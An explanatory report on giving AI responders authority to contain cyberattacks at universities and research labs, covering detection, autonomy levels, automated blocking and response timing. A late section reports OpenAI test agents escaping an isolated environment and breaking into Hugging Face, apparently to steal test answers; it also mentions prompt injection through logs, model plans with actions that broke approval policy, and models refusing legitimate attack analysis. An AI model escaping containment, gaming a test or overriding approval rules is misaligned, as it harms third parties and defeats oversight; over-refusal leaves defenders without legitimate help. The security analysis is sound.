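# Automatic AI containment of cyberattacks in research networks: benefits, false alarms and human oversight

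## Intrusion detection, containment and research networks

An intrusion detection system is software that watches network traffic, logs or individual machines and raises an alert when activity looks like an attack. Containment is an action that stops an incident from spreading, such as blocking an address, disabling an account or cutting a machine off the network. Software usually does the monitoring and people take most of the containment actions, although some research networks have blocked hostile addresses automatically for years. Universities, federal laboratories and energy research sites can now install an AI responder, a system that uses machine learning or a language model to choose containment actions and can carry them out.

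Such a system can act before anyone has read the alert. It can also act against a legitimate user, machine or data flow. This is called wrongful containment, and at a research site it may break a file transfer or stop an experiment. Deciding how much authority to give the system requires some vocabulary, which is easiest to learn by following one login.

### One login, from log entry to recovery

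Suppose someone signs in to a postdoctoral researcher's university account at 2:40 a.m., using the correct password, from a country where the account has never been used before. The researcher may be at a conference, or someone in that country may have bought the password. The login server cannot distinguish between these cases, and it writes one line to its log with the account name, the time, the source address and the word "success".

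That line records an event. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the incident-response guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets. Events are numerous, and most are harmless. At Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, a detector that looks for hostile scanning counted about 185 million new network connections in roughly one day, according to *Scan-detection Internals* (Sharma, 2016). The base rate is the share of monitored events that are really attacks, and much of the trouble with automatic alarms comes from how low it is.

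The detector checks the login against preset rules or learned patterns for identifying suspicious activity, and sends an alert to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors alerts and responds to incidents. At a small university, the SOC may be two people who also look after the firewall.

In triage, the next step, an analyst does a preliminary check of whether something bad has really happened, then judges how severe and urgent it is. The strange login alone is weak evidence, so the analyst looks for a second sign. The University of Alabama in Huntsville's *Possible Compromised Account Procedures* sorts such signs into tiers. The yellow tier includes notifications from internal security tools, emails that the user confirms not having sent, and a new device in Duo (a service that asks for a second confirmation at login) that does not belong to the user. If a new Duo device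 appeared on our researcher's account at 2:44, the evidence is much stronger. Once the evidence meets the site's criteria, the team declares an incident, which is roughly an occurrence that endangers information or systems without lawful authority, or that breaks security policy.

Some universities disable an account as soon as they suspect it has been compromised. Wake Forest University's *Compromised Account Or Locked Out of your WFU Account* tells users that the university will do this and then work with the account's owner to restore access. The University of Warwick's *Compromised account process* says that every account it identifies will be disabled immediately, "without exception", and asks people to wait at least two hours before phoning the service desk. Immediate disabling is the right response to a stolen account, but a researcher whose legitimate login from a conference triggers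 a false alarm can lose access to email, files and slides for a morning.

After containment comes eradication, the removal of whatever the attacker left behind, such as the extra Duo device or malware. NIST's guide lists disabling breached accounts under eradication, but when this happens within minutes of the login, it serves to stop the spread and is therefore containment. Recovery is the return to normal, in which the researcher sets a new password and gets the account back. How long this takes can depend on earlier preparation. The University of Illinois' *Security, Password Scramble* (2016) directs locked-out users to an online password manager, which works only if they have already configured their recovery options. Everyone else has to contact a help desk.

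### Match, score, verdict, action

Quite different kinds of software could have flagged that login, and they differ in what they hand over.

A fixed rule checks whether an event meets a condition that someone wrote in advance. A typical rule in Zeek, the open-source network monitor from Berkeley Lab formerly called Bro, counts the distinct addresses that an outside machine tries to reach and flags the machine as a scanner when the count reaches a configurable threshold, 100 by default. Anyone can read such a rule and see why it fired, but it covers only what its author thought of. Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, note that rule-based systems do well against known attack patterns but lack the flexibility to detect new ones.

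Statistical anomaly detection software models normal behaviour and scores how far a new event departs from it. A simple version subtracts the average from the new value and divides by the standard deviation. If a researcher's account downloads an average of 2 gigabytes a night, with a standard deviation of 0.5 gigabytes, then a night with 4 gigabytes scores (4 − 2) / 0.5 = 4. Somebody still has to decide which score deserves an alert. The score measures only how unusual an event is, and an unusual event may have a good reason, such as the researcher having new data.

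A classifier is trained on many past events labeled "attack" or "harmless", and it then assigns one of those labels to new events, often with a number for its confidence. Classifiers can catch patterns that nobody could write down as a rule. However, they depend on their training examples, and Mohsin and colleagues describe one that was highly accurate on known threats but less accurate on novel ones.

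A language-model agent reads the text of logs and alerts, reasons about them and proposes or executes a response. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) describes one way of building such an agent. The developers first fine-tune a language model on incident logs, each paired with a response plan and a written chain of reasoning. In operation, the model reads current logs and threat intelligence and generates several candidate actions. According to the paper, agents that rely on prompting a general-purpose model invent plausible but inappropriate responses, and over a long incident they lose track of what they learned earlier. Reading text also exposes an agent to prompt injection, in which attackers who can write part of a log plant instructions there for the model to follow.

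One response to these faults is to restrict what the model can output. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026), the model can only choose from a fixed list of intents. Ordinary code then uses a template to turn the chosen intent into a command, and checks every argument before sending the command. This limits the ways an action can go wrong, but a permitted action could still target the wrong machine.

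A detector's match, score or verdict has no effect until something turns it into an action. This is commonly a playbook, a prewritten sequence such as "if the verdict is malware, isolate the machine". A detector's sophistication is therefore a poor guide to its power. A crude threshold that triggers a playbook can lock out a whole department, while a very capable language model may have permission only to write suggestions.

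### Who may act

Authority can be divided between the system and people in three basic ways. Under approval before action, the system prepares a response but does not carry it out until a person approves. After the 2:40 login, for example, the account would stay open until an analyst approved disabling it. Under supervision with veto, the system disables the account while a person watches and can stop or reverse the action. Under action without review, the system disables the account and nobody checks that particular decision, although someone may audit a sample of decisions later.

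Practitioners often call the first arrangement "human in the loop" and the second "human on the loop", but they use these labels loosely. Mohsin and colleagues set out five levels of autonomy, from 0 (fully manual) to 4 (fully autonomous), and their level 3 has a human in the loop in its title but on the loop in its description. Their examples are clearer than the labels. At level 2 the software starts to isolate infected machines but waits for confirmation before it acts on critical servers or privileged accounts. At level 3 it removes phishing emails, blocks addresses and isolates machines by itself while analysts supervise. At level 4 it also handles recovery, and people audit it periodically. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) puts "autonomous or semi-autonomous" defensive actions under the single heading of incident-response automation, so a claim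 that a product "automates response" leaves open whether a person must approve its actions.

Mohsin and colleagues also propose a formula for how much autonomy a task should get:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

Here A is autonomy, C is the complexity of the task, R is its risk and T is analysts' trust in the system, each on a scale from 0 to 1, while λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. More complexity or risk lowers autonomy, and more trust raises it. When T is 1, the subtracted term is zero and the system gets full autonomy however risky the task is. Trust in the software and the damage from an error are separate quantities, so a rule that lets the first cancel the second is of little use to someone responsible for a cooling plant.

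A site can automate some containment actions and require human approval for others. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a system that may carry out reversible containment once a second program, the Critic Agent, has validated it, while high-stakes, irreversible changes to the network need a person's approval. This division works only if the software follows it. In *SOCpilot*, Barbieri, Vaz de Meneses and colleagues (2026) had language models from two providers draft response plans for 200 real incidents from a financial-sector SOC, then ran a fixed-rule checker on the plans. The checker removed 466 actions that required approval and broke the site's policy. The plans were drafts for analysts to review, so nothing went wrong in production, but the removals suggest that ordinary code outside the model should enforce the approval requirement.

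### What is different about a research network

Much of the software described so far suits organisations that own their computers, know their staff and can roughly describe a normal day's activity, but research sites fit this description poorly.

Research networks are open on purpose. According to Sharma, Berkeley Lab had about 4,200 employees in 2016, and more than 10,000 visiting scientists used its facilities each year. About two thirds of the visitors came from universities. Visitors bring their own laptops and log in from their home institutions before and after the visit. A login from a new country on an unknown machine, the event that triggered the detector at 2:40, is routine at such a lab.

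A microscope or sequencer often comes with a control computer that the central IT department does not manage, and the security team may not know who owns it. The vendor may forbid changes to its software, or an update may break the control program, so the team cannot install its usual monitoring tools. An AI responder that isolates the computer from the network may be unable to detect that the instrument is in the middle of a three-day measurement.

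Research data also move in quantities that would look suspicious on most company networks. *The Science DMZ* (Dart, Rotman and colleagues, 2013) describes a project that moved 40 terabytes between two US supercomputing centres in less than three days. Data theft can look much the same to a network monitor, because it can also involve a large, sustained transfer to a machine outside the organisation.

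Security teams at research institutions are often small and short of money. In *Science DMZ*, a white paper from the research-security centre Trusted CI, Abhinit, Addleman and colleagues (2022) report that firewalls able to inspect traffic closely at the speeds science needs are too expensive for most research budgets. Even a free monitor like Zeek needs specialist staff to install and run it. Automation would help these small teams most, but they also have the fewest people to supervise it.

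Energy laboratories have a further problem because they also use operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor or control physical equipment such as a microgrid, an accelerator or a cooling plant. Isolating an office laptop is a nuisance for its owner. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation* points out that in OT the same kind of recommendation can disconnect a sensor, trip a relay or stop a controller, turning a software error into a safety incident.

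### The Science DMZ

Many institutions have rebuilt part of their network around large transfers, and the same equipment there has to meet the competing needs of security and science. Eli Dart, an engineer at ESnet, the US Department of Energy's research network, coined the term "Science DMZ" in early 2010, according to ESnet. A DMZ, or demilitarized zone, is a section at the edge of a network with its own security policy. A Science DMZ is for exchanging research data with the outside world.

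The reason for it lies in TCP, the protocol that carries most transfers. TCP slows down whenever packets go missing, because lost packets usually mean congestion. Dart and colleagues use a standard formula for the resulting ceiling:

maximum throughput = (segment size / round-trip time) × (1 / √loss rate)

In 2012 a faulty ESnet router was dropping one packet in 22,000. At that loss rate, with 9,000-byte packets and a round trip of 50 milliseconds, the formula gives a maximum speed of roughly 210 megabits per second on a connection built for 10,000. Firewalls routinely cause this kind of loss. Many contain a set of slower processors with small buffers, which work fine for thousands of office workers reading email but badly for one machine that sends data in enormous bursts.

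So the design routes science traffic around the firewall. Dart and colleagues divide it into four parts: a location at the edge of the network, with as few devices in the path as possible; dedicated machines, called data transfer nodes, that do almost nothing except move data; continuous performance measurement; and a security policy specific to this traffic. The gains can be large. The US weather agency NOAA wanted to retrieve about 170 terabytes of old forecasts, but the data came through its firewall at only 1 to 2 megabytes per second. Even at the higher rate, the transfer would have taken more than two and a half years. A dedicated transfer node reached about 395 megabytes per second, and at that rate the transfer would take five days.

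Without the firewall, protection depends on intrusion detection and on access control lists, which tell the router which addresses and ports may communicate. Dart and colleagues argue that little is lost, since an administrator would have configured the firewall to filter these transfers by address and port anyway. But intrusion detection matters more once the firewall is gone. *100G Intrusion Detection* (Stoffer, Sharma and Krous, 2015) explains that the detector at Berkeley Lab works on a copy of the traffic, so inspection cannot slow a transfer down. The detector can still trigger blocks, which do affect the real traffic. To keep up with the volume, the system stops analysing the bulk of certain very large flows but continues to log them. The detector therefore has little information beyond endpoints and timing about the transfers that most resemble theft.

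Where a block is applied also matters because it changes the blast radius, the number of users, machines or services an action can affect. Abhinit and colleagues warn that any automated response by routers or switches, beyond sending an alert, needs careful design because a false alarm could have wide-ranging impact. A filter on a single server affects only that server, but on a Science DMZ, one wrong entry in a router's list can cut off a whole collaboration.

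### The decision

The chief information security officer, sometimes together with a laboratory director or facility manager, usually decides which containment actions an AI responder may take, on which systems, and under which of the three arrangements. According to *SENTINEL-RL*, security chiefs ask about five things before they authorise an agent: what the consequences of false positives will be, whether they can reverse the agent's actions, how to test containment safely, whether the records will satisfy an auditor, and when a person must step in.

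Practitioners disagree about even the simplest automated action. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), an interview study, one participant considered automated actions too risky. Another thought delay was more dangerous, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. That argument is about accounts, so a site that accepts it for the login at 2:40 still has to decide separately about the transfer node and the cooling plant.

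## Containment that research networks already automate

Research sites were blocking hostile outside addresses at the edge of their networks long before language models existed. *Automated Defense* (Bannatwala, Krieibich and Sharma, 2024) dates Berkeley Lab's first such control, a list of refused addresses on the border router, to 1994. Indiana University, the University of Illinois, the University of Minnesota and the University of California, Santa Cruz later built their own systems. These sites' experience shows which actions are easy to automate and why, which is useful to anyone deciding what an AI responder may do.

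### From first contact to release

Zeek works on a copy of the traffic, so it needs a separate channel to a device that can stop packets. A machine on the internet might try one laboratory address after another, looking for computers that accept remote logins.

Zeek first has to recognise this as a scan. Its older counting rule, with a threshold of 100 addresses, is slow, and the 2016 talk *Stopping Scanners Early and Quickly* describes faster methods in use at Berkeley Lab. One compares each incoming connection with a table of the services that the lab's machines offer. Three attempts to reach services that don't exist can be enough to identify the source as a scanner, although the threshold varies with the popularity of the port. Another counts attempts to reach addresses that the lab has never assigned.

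Another method, sequential hypothesis testing, treats each successful or failed connection as evidence. Suppose that 80% of a harmless visitor's connections succeed, but only 20% of a scanner's. A scanner's connection is then four times as likely to fail as a harmless visitor's (0.8 / 0.2), and after n failures in a row the likelihood ratio is 4ⁿ. If the site requires a ratio of at least 99 before it acts, it will act after four failures in a row (256), since three give a ratio of only 64. Each success divides the ratio by four. According to the talk, four or five attempts are enough in practice.

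The talk includes a log of one scanner, which the speaker picked by hand to show how the detection methods differ. The service table flagged it after three machines, and the sequential test flagged it 32 seconds later, after four. The counting rule then supplied with Zeek took nearly five minutes and 25 machines, and the older one took more than ten minutes and 101 machines.

Zeek then records a notice, and a script written by the site links that type of notice to an action, such as blocking. In *Providing Dynamic Control to Passive Network Security Monitoring*, Amann and Sommer (2015) give an example of a few lines that drops all traffic from the source for 10 minutes if the notice is an address scan or a port scan. Their Zeek component, NetControl, turns this into a rule with an action (drop), a target (the real traffic rather than the copy), an address and a time limit.

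As Zeek's *NetControl Framework* explains, the site can first run its own checks, which can change the rule or discard it, for example because the address belongs to the site itself. NetControl then passes the rule to a backend, which is code that communicates with one router, switch or firewall. If that backend rejects the rule, NetControl tries the backend with the next lower priority. Once a device has installed the rule, Zeek logs the success. When the time limit expires, the device deletes the rule, either by itself or on NetControl's command. An operator can also remove the rule early.

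Network hardware can hold only a limited number of rules. One switch that Amann and Sommer tested had room for just two sets of 3,072. Zeek therefore offers a scheme called catch and release, which by default blocks an address for 10 minutes and watches for it for an hour. If the address reappears, Zeek blocks it for an hour, and further reappearances extend the block to a day and then a week. Any traffic from the address triggers the longer block, whether or not it looks hostile. This works well against scanners, which tend to come back. But if Zeek wrongly blocks a collaborator whose software automatically retries a transfer, the retries alone could extend the block from 10 minutes to a week.

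### What the daily figures count

Amann and Sommer report that Berkeley Lab blocked an average of 6,000 to 7,000 addresses a day, and Indiana University 500 to 600. Both sites used their own custom software rather than NetControl. The paper also reports that Berkeley blocked an average of 269 addresses an hour on one day in 2015 and 308 on another, or about 6,500 and 7,400 a day, which roughly matches its stated average. Indiana carried out 23,875 blocks in May 2015, or about 770 a day. This is higher than its stated average, possibly because the monthly figure counts blocks while the daily figure counts addresses, and the same address can be blocked several times.

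Berkeley's volumes as of 2023 are far larger. Bannatwala and colleagues list about 200,000 null routes a day, which make a router discard traffic instead of forwarding it, and 300,000 to 600,000 blocks a day on particular ports. They give the same range for each of two newer kinds of filter. These figures shouldn't be added together, because several controls can apply to one address and a repeat block may count twice. The null routes alone are about 30 times the 2015 figure, but the lab also added equipment that can block far more addresses at once, so attacks didn't necessarily grow as much.

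The lab adds 200,000 null routes a day, more than two every second, so no team could approve them individually. One slide appears to summarise a single day, with 1.3 billion attempted connections, about 200 alarms sent to people and one incident. Automatic blocking at Berkeley deals with the many crude attacks, and people handle the rest.

Figures from other sites measure different things. The National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois has run a black hole router, a system that manages null routes, since 2015. *CAUDIT* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2019) reports that on a typical day in September 2018 the router's list held 300,000 addresses, of which 137,000 tried to connect. It also reports an average of 57 million blocked login attempts a day, a figure that includes repeated attempts by the same attacker. A Duke University student project handout, *Black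 Hole Routing for Enhanced Network Security*, says that the university's security office blocks more than a million addresses daily, which may be the length of the list rather than the number of new blocks.

### Illinois: longer blocks for repeat offenders

The Urbana campus of the University of Illinois also blocks attackers automatically. According to Technology Services at Illinois' *Network Security Monitoring and Attack Blocking* (2021), the length of a block depends on how many times the campus has blocked the address before. Addresses with earlier blocks are blocked for longer, so a mistaken first block is short.

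Other universities can copy this arrangement cheaply. UC Santa Cruz used Zeek for detection and BHR, an open-source black hole router package, to queue the blocks. Everything except the border router was open source, according to EDUCAUSE's *Toss Attackers Into a Black Hole with Open-Source Software*, a 2016 conference listing.

Operators still need to choose block lengths carefully. The sample configuration in *Bro Integration for BHR* has a default block of 60 minutes, a 30-minute block for port scans, and a scaling factor of 8 for addresses in China. If the factor multiplies the default, as its name suggests, a mistaken block of default length would cut off a collaborator in Boston for one hour and a collaborator in Beijing for eight. A university with many Chinese partners might want a lower factor.

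It is also hard to know how often these systems are wrong. Cao and colleagues cannot quantify false positives at NCSA because they don't know whether every listed address is malicious. The security team instead watches the help-desk inbox for reports from legitimate users who cannot log in, and it had seen none when the paper was written. This is only partly reassuring, because the router discards traffic without telling the sender. A researcher abroad would see the connection hang and might blame the hotel's wireless network. If 0.1% of the 300,000 listed addresses were there by mistake, 300 addresses would be wrongly blocked, and their users might never report it.

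### Minnesota: checks, expiry and a log

Before the University of Minnesota automated its blocks, people edited router lists by hand, which was slow, and the entries never expired. Murphy, Farmer and Amesbury, two network engineers and a security analyst at the university, described the replacement in 2022. The security team's software sends each block request to a controller, which passes it to the border routers.

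The controller checks the request first. The engineers list several things to guard against, including requests to block 0.0.0.0/0, which stands for every IPv4 address, and requests that cover too large a range (the limit appears to be 256 IPv4 addresses). Blocks expire automatically. The controller also keeps a log that the help desk can read, so when someone calls about a failed connection, staff can find out whether the university caused it.

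Minnesota started with password guessing against SSH, a protocol for logging in to a computer remotely. SSH identifies each login clearly as a success or failure. The software collects the sources of failed logins, removes any that have also logged in successfully recently, and blocks those above a limit, such as 15 failures in 15 minutes. It blocks repeat offenders for longer. The exemption for successful logins protects researchers who have forgotten a password, but it could also spare an attacker who has just guessed one.

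Murphy and colleagues warn that a block can hit the wrong party in two ways. The first is spoofing, where the sender writes someone else's address on the packet as its source. The block then falls on the owner of that address, which may be what the attacker wants. Spoofing is much harder once a TCP connection is established, because the two machines must exchange replies before they can continue, so Minnesota treats established connections as good evidence of who is responsible. The quickest scan detectors give up some of this protection because they act on the opening packet without waiting for a reply.

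The other problem is that many organisations place hundreds of users behind one public address through network address translation. If one infected laptop at a partner university starts guessing passwords, blocking its public address can cut off everyone at that university who shares it.

A null route also affects people inside the site, because it discards their traffic to the blocked address. Murphy and colleagues note that "nobody cares if you cut off an SSH password guesser", but everybody cares if the address belongs to fbcdn.net, which delivers Facebook's images and video. Berkeley seems to have had this problem, since one of the questions in *Automated Defense* is whether the audience knows that "aashish blocked Facebook", and Aashish Sharma is one of the presenters.

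### What makes an action suitable

Blocking outside scanners suits automation partly because the evidence against them is strong. Hardly anyone has an innocent reason to contact dozens of unused addresses. NCSA strengthened this evidence by setting up a decoy SSH server across 65,536 addresses that no legitimate machine used, so it could label every login attempt there as hostile.

Errors also do limited harm. A mistaken block usually affects one outside party, often one that has no business with the site, and it expires automatically. A missed scanner also does little harm, because it will probably try again and give the detector another chance. The site can therefore choose cautious thresholds for blocking. *Stopping Scanners Early and Quickly* explicitly accepts false negatives but not false positives.

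Even here, some legitimate traffic looks like scanning whatever the threshold. The talk lists web spiders, Xbox games and perfSONAR, a tool that research networks use to measure their own performance. A site that depends on perfSONAR to keep its transfers fast has to put the measuring machines on a list of addresses that the software may never block.

### A ladder of actions

The ratings below apply the same considerations to other containment actions, from those a site can automate easily to those that need much more care. They are judgements based on how each action works, not measurements.

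| Action | Reversibility | Blast radius | Certainty of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block an outside address on one port | High: the block expires | One service, for everyone behind the address | High for repeated failed logins, lower where spoofing is easy |
| Block an outside address completely | High: the block expires | Everyone behind the address, and local users who need to reach it | High for password guessing or contact with unused addresses |
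| Block a range of outside addresses | High, but more people lose time | Possibly a whole partner institution | Lower: many addresses in the range may have done nothing |
| Quarantine a user's laptop | Fairly high, once someone has checked it | Usually one person | Moderate: the owner can explain unusual activity |
| Disable an account | Access returns, but missed work may not | One person, across many services | Moderate: a stolen login can look like a real one |
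| Isolate an internal server | The connection returns, but interrupted work may not | Every user and machine that depends on it | Often low: maintenance can look like an attack |

The order in the table can change with how a device or account is used. A laptop that controls a telescope belongs near the bottom, with the servers, and an account that runs a shared data service can matter more than most machines.

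Berkeley Lab has been able to deny network addresses to its own machines since 2004, and does so mainly because of malware and copyright complaints. Bannatwala and colleagues report 3 to 10 of these actions a day, compared with hundreds of thousands of blocks on outsiders. The lab also uses a related control ten or more times a day that sends the user to a server explaining the problem. Zeek offers a similar control that answers every web request from a quarantined machine with a warning page telling the user what to do next. This is considerate to someone using a laptop, but an unattended instrument's control computer has nobody there to read the page.

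NCSA blocks outside addresses automatically but relies on operators to isolate internal machines. Its auditing software checks internal SSH servers for changes in their version or fingerprint, a code that identifies the server, because either change can mean that an attacker has replaced the login program. When the software finds a suspicious change, it alerts the operators, who isolate the machine and then email or meet its owner. Over a year, Cao and colleagues counted 5,500 version changes and 2,820 fingerprint changes across 1,600 machines. Upgrades and reinstallations also cause these changes, and the whole deployment found only eight vulnerable machines in 463 days. If the software had isolated a server at every change, nearly all of its actions would have been wrongful containment.

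### Why success against scanners does not carry over

The national laboratory at Berkeley already takes hundreds of thousands of automatic actions a day without a person approving each one. Nearly all of them are easy containment decisions, such as blocking scanners, so even many more of them would provide little evidence of how well an AI responder would choose which internal servers to isolate.

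Some attacks also look nothing like mass password guessing. In April 2018, NCSA learned that an attacker had entered a machine used by a major science project. The attacker had a legitimate user's password, probably stolen from a compromised computer in the United Kingdom, and had replaced the login program with one that recorded other people's passwords. NCSA investigated after a user reported that connections to Fermilab, another laboratory, were failing. By then, suspicious addresses had used the account for about two weeks. To catch this attack, an AI responder would have to tell a thief from a scientist when both have the right password, which blocking scanners never requires.

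Automatic expiry greatly limits the effect of mistakes against outsiders, but it is also less useful for a server. A site can block a scanner again if it returns after a ten-minute block, whereas an attacker may get back into a compromised server and continue if its isolation ends after ten minutes. Keeping the server isolated until someone has examined it avoids this, but a wrong decision then lasts until a person is available. At a small site on a Friday night, that could mean waiting until Monday.

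The existing systems mostly follow fixed rules and take fixed actions. Their record is little evidence of how well a language model would perform if it read a set of alerts and decided for itself whether to block an address, disable an account or isolate a server. The surrounding controls are easier to reuse. If the model could act only by sending requests to a controller like Minnesota's, the same range limits, expiry times and logs would apply to it, though the site would have to make sure that the model could not switch them off. BHR's *REST API Specification* includes an option, marked as dangerous, that skips the list of protected addresses. The software that passes on the model's requests should refuse any that use this option.

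## What faster containment gains

If an alert arrives while the analyst is asleep, the intruder gets several more hours. Containing the attack immediately prevents harm only if the intruder would have done damage in that time. To estimate how often this happens, a security chief needs to know how fast attackers move and how long people take to stop them.

### How fast intruders move

The security company CrowdStrike tracks breakout time, the period between an intruder's first access and the move to a second machine. In criminal intrusions in 2025, breakout time averaged 29 minutes, and the fastest was 27 seconds (CrowdStrike, 2026). The company calls this a 65% increase in speed, which implies an average of about 48 minutes in 2024. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) mentions an intrusion in which data theft began within four minutes.

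Once an intruder has reached a second machine, isolating the first no longer ends the attack. Breakout time, which is how long the intruder takes to get that far, is therefore a reasonable deadline for containing a single machine, though it doesn't measure when the intruder starts encrypting files. The 29-minute figure is an average, so if a few slow intrusions pull it up, more than half of intruders may break out faster.

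Some criminals specialise in breaking into networks, then hand the access to another group that may deploy ransomware. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, reports that the median time from first access to hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. It fell so far because the first group now often installs the second group's malware during the original break-in. The second group can therefore start work after 22 seconds, but the damage comes later. Hand-offs appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Still, a team that once had a working day to clean up a routine malware infection may now find a ransomware group's tools already on the machine.

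None of these figures is specific to universities or laboratories. Chapman (2026), in *Stay Ahead of Ransomware*, cautions that each company's statistics reflect its own clients. He also describes CrowdStrike cases in which intruders touched only one managed machine during a three-hour attack and otherwise worked through unmonitored ones. In another case, attackers distributed ransomware from an unpatched webcam. An AI responder that relies on monitoring tools would miss an intruder who stays on a laboratory's unmanaged instrument computers.

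### How long people take

The defender's time includes the delay before the detector raises an alert, the wait until someone opens it, the investigation and the containment action. An AI responder can remove the wait and shorten the investigation, but it still can't start until the detector raises the alert.

Merced College, a California community college with more than 10,000 students, spent 30 to 45 minutes investigating each incident before it used automatic response. This figure comes from *Merced College*, a customer story by Darktrace, which sells the college its detection software. Suppose that an alert appears five minutes after first access, an analyst opens it ten minutes later, and the investigation takes 35 minutes. The analyst would be ready to isolate the machine after 50 minutes, but an intruder with the average breakout time of 29 minutes would have moved to another machine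 21 minutes earlier. Software that acts one minute after the alert would isolate the machine at six minutes, soon enough to stop that intruder but too late to stop the four-minute theft or the 27-second breakout.

Nights and weekends make a much larger difference. A SOC that works from 9 to 5 on weekdays covers 40 of the week's 168 hours. The rest consists of four 16-hour nights and one 64-hour weekend, and an alert that arrives during one of these gaps waits, on average, half the length of the gap. If alerts arrive evenly through the week, the average wait is:

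(4 × 16²/2 + 64²/2) / 168 ≈ 15 hours

Attackers who choose their moment can make it longer.

An on-call rota would also save most of the 15 hours, so it would be unfair to credit them all to an AI responder. If someone starts work within 30 minutes of every urgent page, the average wait falls to at most 23 minutes (30 × 128/168). With investigation time added, this is still too slow for many breakouts. A rota is also hard on small teams, since each person in a two-person SOC would be on call every other night. An AI responder is most useful for sites that cannot staff a rota and for attacks that finish before the person on call can start work.

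Darktrace reports that detection and response at Merced now take "just minutes", and that its software can act by itself at night, at weekends and on holidays. Yet the headline figures in the same account show only a 10% reduction in the mean times to detect and respond, which would cut 45 minutes to about 40. The two claims may refer to different things, but the account doesn't explain the difference.

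The account also has no comparison group. The college began building its security department in 2023 and was connecting its other security tools at around the same time, which could have shortened investigations by itself. A small team reports that it found the software useful, but its account provides little evidence about how much damage faster containment prevented. It describes no particular attack that the software stopped and gives no count of the automatic actions that affected legitimate users.

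### The intrusion into Hugging Face

A much better documented case comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two of its models. The models ran as agents in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. They got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to steal the answers to the test.

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. A malicious dataset had run code on a machine that processes uploaded data, and from there the intruder spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. The company's later timeline, quoted at length in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, an average of 2.7 a minute. That period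 includes the escape from OpenAI's environment. Most of the actions failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

The decisive steps came on Saturday 11 July, the busiest day, with 7,677 actions. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the agent gained full control of a production machine at 19:53 and enrolled it in the company's private network at 21:23. At 22:43 it used a stolen credential to get administrator access to several clusters. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says the agent went from running code in one worker process to controlling parts of several clusters in under 13 hours.

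Two hours and 50 minutes passed between 19:53 and 22:43. No one was paged, but an analyst who answered a page within half an hour would have had more than two hours to stop the agent before it got that administrator access.

Hugging Face already used a language model to sort its security alerts, and the company reports that it discovered the compromise by correlating several signals. But according to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), the system rated the attack's severity incorrectly and failed to alert the person on call. *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents*, by the security company Kaspersky, gives a similar account and adds that the defences had blocked many attempts of one type over several days without anyone reacting. In contrast, noze blames a lack of correlation between the signals, which conflicts with Hugging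 Face's account. The company has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

An AI responder could easily have failed in the same way. If it acts only on alerts rated high severity, it won't respond to an attack whose alert is rated too low, however fast it is. A lower threshold might have caught this attack, but the responder would then also have acted on many more harmless alerts.

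The containment actions that are easiest to automate would probably not have stopped this intruder either. ZenML describes an agent that kept restarting from new temporary machines and switched to another route whenever a channel closed, so blocking addresses one by one would have achieved little. The security team instead shut down the component the agent had entered through and cut off access to the internal network. Both actions can affect many legitimate users, so a site would have good reason to have a person approve them first.

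David Mytton, chief executive of the security company Arcjet, argues in SC Media that defence "has to run at the same speed as the attack". This is true of detection, since nobody can read thousands of log entries as they arrive. But to respond to the attack's 17,600 actions, the defenders only had to find the way in and close it, which took two well-chosen actions.

The delay did Hugging Face less harm than it might have. The only customer content the agent accessed was five datasets, which seem to be connected to the test and a related one. The company found no tampering with public models or datasets, but it had to rebuild clusters and replace many credentials. The agent was looking for answers, and Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee whom Forlini quotes, says it made every destructive cloud request as a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. A ransomware group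 with the same access could have done far more damage that weekend.

AI was more clearly useful in the investigation afterwards. Hugging Face ran language-model agents over the log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the timeline and list the credentials that the intruder had touched. The company estimates that this took hours instead of days. The intruder had compressed and encrypted much of its data, and according to noze a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets. The rest appeared once the team worked out the encryption key. Identifying stolen credentials also helps containment, because they keep working if nobody knows to revoke them.

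The first models Hugging Face tried, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, refused much of this work because their safety restrictions could not distinguish analysing an attack from launching one. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines. A site that builds an AI responder on a hosted model should check beforehand that the model will process real attack commands. Otherwise, the model may refuse during an incident.

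OpenAI's experience shows that having staff on call doesn't guarantee quick containment, because they may decide that an alert can wait. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to scanning inside its research network. The staff on call looked at the alert promptly, traced the scanning to agents in a hacking test, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. Heavy agent activity continued until it made a server unavailable on 4 July, and OpenAI took the server offline the next day. The agents later reached Hugging Face through a different vulnerability, so stopping the June run might not have prevented the attack.

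### Attacks that take minutes and attacks that take months

Faster containment helps most when a single step in an attack does a lot of damage. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups now delete backups and attack the storage beneath virtual machines, which can disable every virtual machine on it at once. Isolating the first machine the intruder compromised shortly before that step could save an entire computing cluster. Speed also matters against malware that spreads by itself, because each newly infected machine can infect others.

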